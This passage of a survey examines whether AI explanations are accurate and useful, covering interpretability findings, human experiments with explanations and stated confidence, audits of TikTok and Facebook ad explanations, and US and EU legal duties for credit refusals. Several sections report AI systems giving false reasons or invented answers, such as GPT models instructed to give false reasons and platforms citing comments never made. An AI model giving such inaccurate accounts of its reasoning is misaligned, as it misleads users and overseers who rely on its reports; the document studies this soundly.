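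*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) locates a mechanism that determines whether a model answers a question or declines. The paper finds such a mechanism in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no definite answer and questions about passages that lack the information needed.

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku described a mechanism that affects whether the model answers questions about people. By default, a group of features leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress this default, and the model answers. With an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, the default stays active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names, the model claimed that Batkin was a chess player.

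The same error can occur without any intervention if the model recognises a name but has learned little else about the person, because the signal tracks whether the name is familiar, not whether the model has learned the fact the user wants. This could happen with a moderately well-known researcher. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. Kalai's team did not examine the chatbots' activations, so a misfiring familiarity signal is only one possible explanation.

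## Experiments on how people use explanations and stated uncertainty

Accurate explanations and honest statements of doubt are useful only if people respond to them correctly. Researchers test this by showing people an AI system's answers, some of them wrong, and recording which ones they accept. Most of these experiments vary only whether the answer is right, so they show whether explanations help people catch a system's mistakes, but not whether people notice when an explanation misdescribes the system. A few vary the accuracy of the explanation itself.

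### When the explanation is inaccurate

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations at four levels of accuracy. They showed 200 online participants, all with university degrees, jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained a planted peak (class A) or valley (class B), hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A coloured highlight supposedly marked the part of the curve that determined the AI's decision. For one group, the highlight was centred on the planted feature. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the feature.

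Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. This tests simulatability with people as the observers.

| Overlap with the real feature | Correct predictions | Named the real pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

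When the highlight was shifted by 30%, people did barely better than guessing, and shifting it further made little difference. The result for the 85% group is inconclusive because the true loss compared with the accurate highlight could be anywhere from zero to about 15 percentage points. Many people did not realise that the explanations had not helped them. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with accurate highlights.

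Accurate highlights didn't help everyone either. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions correctly, while many others stayed near chance. When asked what pattern the AI was using, nine of those 23 described the wrong one and two described none. The highlights showed people where to look, but they had to work out for themselves what mattered there. Every group saw some kind of highlight, so the experiment can't show whether an inaccurate explanation is worse than none.

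Baer and colleagues also summarise three earlier experiments that compared correct explanations with plainly incorrect ones. Incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, recognising architectural styles and solving logic puzzles. In the architecture experiment, people also did worse when they later worked without the AI. However, explanations that were wrong about the bird or the building may still have described the model accurately.

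People recognise false explanations more easily when they can compare them with others. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using an AI assistant to choose headlines. The assistant was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and for some headlines the researchers had told it to give a false reason. Participants trusted the responses with false reasons about as much as the rest when they rated them one at a time, but ranked them lower when they saw responses side by side. People normally see one response at a time, so the ratings are closer to ordinary use. However, participants only reported their trust and didn't have to act on it, and the researchers didn't check that the supposedly genuine reasons matched what the models had done.

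People may also be less suspicious of a bad explanation when the answer is correct. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research showing that most people who see a correct answer with a flawed explanation try to reconcile the two instead of doubting the answer. They are more likely to question the answer if a visual explanation and a written one conflict.

### Explanations that match expert knowledge

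He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, gave doctors deliberately faulty explanations. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital cases, first unaided, then with an AI-suggested dose, and finally with both the dose and an explanation. The average difference between their doses and those of a specialist panel fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The last decrease was not statistically significant, but the clinicians' confidence rose at each stage, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

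For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations so that the patient's details were matched with the wrong effects. The benefit of the AI's help shrank or reversed, especially for the four junior clinicians. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop could be due to clinicians sensibly becoming less sure. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the test involved only eight clinicians and ten cases.

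The explanations that helped were not necessarily accurate. He and colleagues had built medical rules into the explanation method, for example to rule out explanations in which a rise in blood sugar lowered the recommended dose, but had not changed the model that set the dose. If that model did respond to blood sugar in the wrong direction, the revised explanation would hide the fault. The experiment therefore compares explanations that doctors find plausible with ones they should find implausible. It doesn't test whether doctors can tell when a plausible explanation misdescribes what the model did.

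### Whether readers can follow a chain of thought

Even when a model's reasoning text does influence its answer, readers may misjudge how. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from chains of thought by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and checked whether the model then wrote a different sentence at a later point. They asked 80 people with degrees which of four earlier sentences changed the later one when deleted. Participants answered 50 questions each and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

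In one example, a model working out how far a man runs in a week writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Of the four candidate sentences, the one that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model wrote about what it should find first. Another candidate looks like the obvious source because it states the length of the sprints.

The test is stricter than most readers need. Deleting a remark about going step by step may change the order in which a model writes things without changing how it solves the problem. The low score shows that people can't predict how the text would continue if a sentence were removed, but it is weaker evidence that they would misunderstand which facts or calculations led to the final answer.

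### When the answer is wrong

Experiments from before chatbots became common cast doubt on the idea that explanations help people catch an AI's errors. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan and Marusich found that people made better decisions when they saw an AI's prediction, but there was no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation helped further. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations gave no significant improvement over displaying the AI's confidence. On beer reviews and law-school admission questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

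A large medical experiment gave a similar result in 2023. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to judge the causes of patients' breathing failure. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model's predictions and some with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time, and their accuracy changed as follows:

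| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, a change that was not statistically significant. The uncertainty range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians' accuracy still fell sharply when they saw these explanations.

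Later medical studies have more mixed results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlighted images raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

Written reasoning was more helpful to radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, while the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who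 saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list improved accuracy by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped doctors judge whether to follow the advice. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list. When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% for those who saw the reasoning. But the rate was 25% to 31% for those who saw mainly the diagnosis. Compared with that group, radiologists who saw the reasoning seem to have done better mostly because they followed correct advice more often.

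They also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The advantage over a plain diagnosis remained after a statistical model adjusted for this difference in accuracy. It disappeared when the researchers kept only cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong, but this also removed cases in which the format could have mattered most.

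Errors in the reasoning itself made little difference. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it 91% of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was medically correct and 94% if it was not. The researchers did not assign these errors at random, so the cases may have differed in other ways. A doctor can also reach the right diagnosis independently and ignore a bad argument for it.

### Two versions of the persuasion paradox

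*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the experiment, 27 students attempted visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one missing. They solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% when they also saw an explanation. Their confidence stayed about the same when they saw only the answer, but rose when they also saw the explanation.

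Cohen and colleagues then assigned 100 other students to five groups of 20, gave each group a different form of help, and had all of them solve ten hard puzzles. The AI was right on six and wrong on four. In a separate experiment, 80 students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with the same mix of right and wrong AI answers. An AI error counted as corrected only if the student chose the right answer.

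| Task and help given | Followed AI when right | Corrected AI when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The first version of the paper presented the puzzle result as a paradox, in which fluent explanations increase people's confidence and reliance while making them less able to correct errors. It reported a highly significant difference in error correction between the groups. But in both tasks it gave the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy, so at least one figure in each pair was probably wrong.

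In the revised version, the difference in error correction on the puzzles narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). The title no longer mentions a paradox, and the paper concludes that the best kind of help depends on the task, which fits the evidence better. Each group had twenty students who saw four AI errors each, so the correction rates of 16.2% and 37.5% represent only 13 and 30 corrections out of 80. The two groups also saw answers from different models, whose errors may not have been equally easy to spot.

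On the LSAT, explanations were better than probabilities at every part of the task. Accuracy was 72.5% for students who saw the AI's own explanations, 55.5% for those who saw explanations written by experts, and 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. One likely reason the explanations helped is that LSAT questions are also verbal arguments, so students can check one against the other more easily than they can check a paragraph against a pattern of shapes.

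### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and showed each of them eight answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25, each with a different kind of explanation, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The published results give these rates:

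| Explanation shown | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

According to the paper's abstract, chains of thought and one-sided arguments led people to accept answers whether or not they were right. The figures support this only weakly. The full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by 2. False trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%.

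Arguments on both sides gave the lowest rate of false trust, 40.9%, and were the only type of help that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers in this sample. However, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of six points is about six judgements. The result is promising but needs a larger test.

These arguments could not have been a reliable account of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers, because a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them afterwards. Participants rated the chains of thought and their summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although only the chains of thought were written during that process.

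### How people read confidence

Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' estimates of how likely those answers were to be right. They measured how much worse readers' confidence was than the models' at matching the models' actual accuracy (the calibration gap) and at separating right answers from wrong ones (the discrimination gap).

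People who saw the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A developer who lengthens explanations to make a system more transparent could therefore make overconfidence worse.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied how certain the explanations sounded. When they selected the wording that matched a model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed for all three models tested. People's confidence was still generally less well calibrated than the models'. The researchers selected the wording after collecting the responses, so the result estimates what a system with well-matched wording could achieve. The improvement also depends on the model's internal confidence being useful.

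The wording of uncertainty also affects how much people rely on AI answers. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people were less likely to agree with the system and more accurate overall. These phrases reduced people's reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

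People may not be able to use numerical confidence scores, even though numbers are more precise than phrases. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability but didn't improve their decisions. One reason is that a score of 70% doesn't show which three answers in ten are wrong. Another is that doubting an answer helps only if the person can find a better one. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, students without AI were right only 24.6% of the time, so they would usually have done better to accept an answer with a 40% chance of being right than to replace it with their own.

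A probability display can also mislead people if the model is poorly calibrated. On the LSAT questions, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. That may be why students who saw the probabilities did slightly worse overall than those who saw only the answer (47.0% vs. 48.5%). The puzzle model spread its probabilities more widely, which gave students a reason to consider other options.

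One response is to use a person's judgement only when the AI is not confident. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's top two probabilities were far apart, and otherwise used the student's choice. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for students who saw the probabilities and made every decision themselves. The calculation reused those students' answers, so this method still needs to be tested with new people.

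Bansal and colleagues tried an adaptive display that explained only the AI's top answer when the AI was confident and its top two when it was not. On beer reviews, this reduced the harm from wrong answers while keeping much of the benefit from right ones. The effect was smaller on their other data sets.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations in these experiments rarely enable a person and an AI to do better together than either does alone, mainly because they don't help the person check the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a contract allows a tenant to leave early. The tenant can check this in a few seconds if the AI points to the relevant clause, but still has to read the whole contract if the AI lists the words that most influenced its answer.

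In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had participants find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, where checking the AI's answer without an explanation took a lot of effort, people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made checking easy. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. People also relied less on wrong answers when they had more money at stake, which suggests that they weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it.

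This helps explain the other results. A student can test the steps of an LSAT argument against the question, and an argument against an answer gives the reader a specific error to look for. A doctor cannot tell from a highlighted lung whether the shading means pneumonia. Similarly, Palod and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

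But ease of checking can't fully explain the results. The images in the study by Jabbour and colleagues showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, yet clinicians still did much worse with its predictions. The clinicians may not have understood what the highlighted areas meant, or they may have noticed the problem but not known how much to discount the diagnosis.

An explanation can also make an answer easy to check without being accurate. The contract clause would help the tenant even if the AI had guessed the answer and then searched for a clause to support it.

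### Online participants and short tasks

Many of these experiments used paid online workers or students, who completed unfamiliar tasks in a single session. Baer and colleagues' participants took a median of 12 minutes, and the researchers could not fully verify how much effort participants made. Short experiments can't show whether people who use a system for months learn where it tends to fail or stop checking it because it is usually right.

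The clinicians misled by the biased model were working in their own field, so lack of expertise doesn't explain all the failures. But they were also judging written cases, and couldn't consult colleagues or re-examine the patient. Spitzer and colleagues note that their experiment covers only one medical specialty at one point in time, and that they did not measure harm to patients.

The high error rates in these experiments also affect the results. Palod and colleagues made half of the AI's answers wrong, and Cohen and colleagues made four in ten wrong, because rare errors would have given them little to measure. On Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, students were more accurate overall with probabilities than with explanations because they corrected more errors, even though they followed right answers less often. If students behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, their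 overall accuracy would be about 81% with explanations and 74% with probabilities. The two accuracies would be equal for an AI that was right about 72% of the time.

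## Audits of deployed explanations and what the law requires

Companies attach automated explanations to adverts, video recommendations and loan refusals. Outsiders usually can't inspect the systems behind these explanations, but they can sometimes prove that an explanation is false. For loan refusals, US law requires the stated reasons to be accurate.

### Testing TikTok's reasons with automated accounts

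TikTok gives users reasons for some of the videos it recommends. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested these reasons with "sockpuppets", automated accounts that pose as ordinary users. They controlled everything the sockpuppets did, so they could compare TikTok's reasons with a complete record of each account's behaviour, as well as with data about the videos.

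TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account that had never posted a comment. That reason is false however the recommendation system works, because there were no comments for it to use. TikTok also always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". A generic reason can be true, but it doesn't explain why TikTok chose one popular video over another.

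This method detects only reasons that conflict with what the account did, so the 34% is not an overall error rate. If an account had watched similar videos but the system hadn't used that history to pick a video, the explanation "you watched similar videos" would match the record but still be false. The audit also can't show why TikTok picked the videos.

Finding the real causes from outside is much harder. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier sockpuppet studies after three years, which took about nine person-months. The results had changed significantly, and using a different measure could produce completely different findings. Watching a video had the strongest effect on later recommendations. But personal data obtained under EU law suggested that TikTok might not have counted the accounts' likes and follows in some of the tests. An auditor who concluded from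 such accounts that likes have little effect could be wrong about ordinary users. A failure to count activity can't explain the false claim about comments, because nobody had commented.

### Buying adverts to check Facebook's explanations

Auditors can test advert explanations more thoroughly, because they can buy adverts and choose the audience themselves. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) reports 96 successful experiments of this kind on Facebook. The researchers collected the explanations Facebook gave to people who received the adverts, and compared them with the audience the researchers had requested. They also gathered 26,000 adverts and explanations from 35 users over five months.

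They distinguish completeness from correctness using the example of an advert aimed at people who like both koalas and kangaroos. An explanation that mentions only koalas is incomplete, and one that mentions wallabies is incorrect. They call an explanation misleading if it says only that the advertiser may have wanted people who like wallabies.

Facebook's explanations were incomplete. When the researchers targeted people interested in both instant messaging and mobile phones, Facebook mentioned only instant messaging. It chose which attribute to show partly by type, putting demographic details before interests and interests before behaviour. It also favoured attributes that more people shared, so an advertiser could hide a sensitive or discriminatory attribute by adding a common one. Quartz reported that Facebook responded by saying it aims to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews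 adverts before publication.

If an advertiser used information from a data broker, Facebook named the broker but not the information, which might be a person's income or whether they owned a home. Andreou and colleagues accept that a short, incomplete explanation can be useful. It is harder to excuse Facebook for always listing location as a possible reason, even though the researchers had not specified a location.

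### When the platform chooses the audience

Advertisers on Facebook no longer have to choose detailed attributes, because Meta's Advantage+ tool uses AI to find an audience from people's past behaviour. Castleman and Korolova's *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) examined how this affects explanations, using 3,868 adverts collected from 201 Facebook users in early 2024.

For 67% of the local adverts examined, such as those for an event in a particular town, the explanation contained only generic details like the user's age, gender, language and presence in the United States. The explanations for another 17% mentioned an interest, and those for 16% mentioned the user's activity.

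Suppose a plumber in Ohio asks to reach any American adult, and Meta's software shows the advert only to people near Ohio. The explanation "The advertiser wants to reach adults in the United States" would accurately describe the plumber's request, but not why the advert reached a particular person. Castleman and Korolova could not see which adverts used Advantage+, so this cause is plausible but unproven. Whatever the cause, a user would learn almost nothing about why they received a local advert.

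In the same study, researchers asked a random half of the participants to tell Facebook to show them fewer adverts about either parenting or weight control. A week later, most explanations for adverts on these topics were still generic, so they didn't tell users why the adverts kept appearing. The request had no statistically significant effect on the share of such adverts. This is only weak evidence that the request does nothing, because the share changed more favourably for both topics among people who made it. For parenting, the share fell from 16.3% to 13.9% among people who made the request and rose from 13.0% to 19.1% among those who didn't.

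### Comparing platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, an EU law that has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to give "meaningful information" about the main parameters behind each advert. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) studied 48,511 explanations that volunteers in Germany had collected with a browser extension. The sample covered Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, and its Facebook data went back to 2017.

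About 99% of the ad explanations on Facebook and Instagram gave specific values, such as an age range, compared with 77% on X. On YouTube, 98.9% were broad statements such as "Your activity". X's explanations never mentioned its own algorithms and nearly always attributed the targeting to the advertiser. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a very specific explanation can still be false.

To examine the accuracy of YouTube's ad explanations, Benzaamia and colleagues made the same 60 searches on the site with four new profiles. They found 11 adverts that appeared for all four. YouTube listed "Search Terms" as a reason for showing these adverts only for the profile with both personalisation and search history switched on. For the other three, it listed only the time of day and general location.

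The researchers conclude that YouTube used the searches in every case but disclosed this selectively, which is reasonable but unproven. A broad advertising campaign could have reached all four profiles without using their searches, and the researchers were more likely to include such campaigns because they chose adverts that appeared for every profile. A profile with no searches, or unrelated ones, would have helped to rule this out.

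Auditors can also compare the explanations a company shows users with its public records. Large platforms must publish a searchable record of their adverts, including how advertisers targeted them. Benzaamia and colleagues found that 46.5% of the targeting attributes Google showed to users were missing from its public record, as were 28.9% of those on X. Some of the records also credited advertisers with choices that controlled experiments traced to the platform. When an explanation and a public record conflict, at least one must be wrong or incomplete, but the conflict alone doesn't show which.

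An outside audit can prove some explanations false or incomplete without access to the model, but it generally can't prove one accurate, because an explanation can match everything an outsider sees and still misstate what the system used. Benzaamia and colleagues note that outsiders depend on what platforms choose to disclose.

The Act is clearer about accuracy in the public record than in the explanations users see. Platforms must make "reasonable efforts to ensure that the information is accurate and complete" in the record. They must give users "meaningful information", which Benzaamia and colleagues interpret as requiring accuracy too. It is also unclear how much detail is required, such as whether a platform that targets men under 30 must disclose exactly that or may state only that it used gender and age (*The EU Digital Services Act*, 2025).

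The Act also provides for official audits, and the auditors can in principle see more than outsiders. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reviewed the auditors' reports on how platforms explain their recommendations and let users opt out of profiling. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the platforms have different users. They also left out how users experience the controls.

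### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

US law is more explicit about accuracy when a lender refuses credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the lender to give the applicant specific principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The regulation's official interpretation requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as Shanklin and colleagues quote it. A lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

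These notices have two main purposes. Lawmakers expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, which works only if the stated reasons are the real ones. They also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so they could improve or correct a mistake in their records.

However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of credit history" may be enough. These provisions also do not require the lender to disclose how reliable the score is or that the applicant only narrowly missed approval.

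Recent changes in US policy have left the duty itself in place:

- In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator responsible for these rules, issued a circular confirming that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms.
- In 2025, the regulator withdrew the circular, along with a later one and much of its other guidance.
- In April 2026, it published a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, without any intent to discriminate.

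The circular had explained an existing duty, so withdrawing it did not abolish that duty. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the Act's requirements, the official interpretation quoted above, and the ban on deliberately treating protected groups differently all remain. Complex models are still not exempt, although lenders no longer have an explicit statement that a model's complexity is no excuse.

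### How a bank could choose the reasons

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select these reasons, for which the company later filed a patent application. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start with a model that estimates the probability that an applicant will default. The bank refuses the application if this probability exceeds a threshold. The procedure then has four steps:

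1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Calculate the difference between the refused applicant's score and the reference applicant's.
3. Divide this difference among the factors, such as credit history and overdue payments.
4. Report the factors with the largest contributions.

The score is the log-odds of default, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default, so a higher score means a higher risk. Each factor's contribution is its Shapley value, with the reference applicant as the fixed baseline.

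Nair and colleagues demonstrated this on simulated data designed to resemble credit-card applications. The reference applicant had a 1.6% probability of default, and the threshold was 25%. They worked through two refused applicants, with probabilities of 29.4% and 85.8%:

| Factor | Contribution, first applicant | Contribution, second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.93 (59.4%) | 1.79 (30.2%) |
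| Recent credit inquiries | 1.17 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Overdue accounts and amounts | 0 | 4.48 (75.7%) |
| Balances | 0.13 (3.9%) | −0.33 (−5.5%) |
| Share of available credit used | 0.02 (0.5%) | −0.02 (−0.3%) |

A notice with two reasons would list the first applicant's short credit history and her recent inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for credit. The second applicant's notice would list overdue payments and credit history. His balances have a negative contribution because they slightly improved his score compared with the reference applicant's.

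The contributions describe the model's score, which may be only part of the decision. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that a person guided by the model often makes the final choice. If a loan officer rejected an applicant because of a suspicious document, even a perfectly accurate breakdown of the score would give the wrong reason.

They also argue that lenders can't meaningfully explain models whose scores jump at fixed points, because two almost identical applicants can get different decisions. But this is mainly an objection to the decision rule. A lender could accurately explain that it refuses applicants with 23 months of credit history and accepts those with 24, even if they found the rule arbitrary.

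### Choices that the law leaves open

Regulation B doesn't prescribe a single method for choosing the principal reasons. Its official interpretation gives two examples. A lender may identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

The choice of comparison can change the reasons given for a denial. In the Wells Fargo example, the first applicant's score was about 0.22 above the threshold on the log-odds scale, but 3.24 above the reference applicant's. The method therefore mostly explains why she was riskier than an exceptionally safe customer, rather than why she narrowly missed approval. If people who just passed had credit histories as short as hers but fewer inquiries, comparing her with them would make inquiries the main reason.

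Nair and colleagues mention several possible reference applicants, including one with typical values and one at the nearest point where the decision would change. They caution that the nearest point depends on an estimated boundary and differs from person to person, which may be hard to explain to customers. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold, because a notice should show the applicant why she was refused and where she fell short. This choice fits the first of the two official examples, but the law doesn't require it.

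Lenders also have to decide which measurements count as one factor. The Wells Fargo model used three measures of overdue payments. Without grouping, the two largest contributions for the second applicant were the number of accounts at least 30 days late (1.85) and the amount overdue (1.71), ahead of credit history (1.57). A two-reason notice would then describe his overdue payments twice and leave out his credit history. Grouping the measures avoids this and reduces comparisons with implausible applicants, such as someone with several late accounts but no overdue amount, for whom the model may be unreliable.

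The hardest choice is how to treat factors that matter only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high credit use together raise the score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent inquiries by 2.5:

| Factor | Contribution under the Wells Fargo method | Drop in score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
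| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would improve the score more. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use was wrong, she would have no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero. A steady income and a guarantor both scored zero for the same reason with the lender that accepted either.

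In the example with four factors, the notice names factors that the model used, and each raised the score. Whether the notice satisfies the law depends on what makes a reason "principal". The Wells Fargo ranking is correct if the principal reason is the factor that accounts for the largest share of the difference from the reference applicant, but wrong if it is the factor whose correction would help most. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and its purposes don't settle which meaning applies.

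Tests of such tools have the same problem. FinRegLab, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested explanation tools for consumer lending in 2023 and assessed the disclosed reasons by different criteria. A lender that relies on a test result would need to show that the test measured what a notice is supposed to convey.

### What EU law requires for automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, which can include a refusal of credit. It also requires companies to provide this information in a concise and intelligible form. An explicit right to "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in the regulation's non-binding introductory text, so lawyers disputed for years whether the GDPR required explanations of individual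 decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice clarified what explanation people are owed for automated decisions in February 2025, in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it.

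The word "actually" in the ruling reasonably implies a duty of accuracy as well as intelligibility, because a clear but invented account would not describe the procedure that the company applied. The ruling doesn't specify how to measure that accuracy. The court suggested that a company might meet the requirement by telling the person how different data would have changed the result. An authority with access to the model could check such a counterfactual.

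A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. That could allow a much stronger check than an outside audit, because someone other than the company would see how the system works.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including many that assess people's creditworthiness. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. The organisation using the system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't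 already provide such a right.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal did not name Article 86, but delaying the rules that define high-risk systems would make the article's practical starting date less certain.

Article 86 doesn't explicitly require explanations to be accurate. A false explanation arguably isn't meaningful, but the article provides no test for whether an explanation is true. Regulation B's official interpretation is the most explicit of these rules about accuracy, since it requires lenders to accurately describe the factors they used.

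EU law treats a system's limits separately from the reasons for a decision. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to describe its capabilities and limitations in the instructions for the organisations that use it. Neither Article 86 of the Act nor the GDPR's right to information expressly requires those organisations to tell the people affected about these limitations. A bank could therefore know that a credit model is unreliable for recent immigrants, use it to refuse one of them a loan, and list only the factors in the score when explaining the decision.
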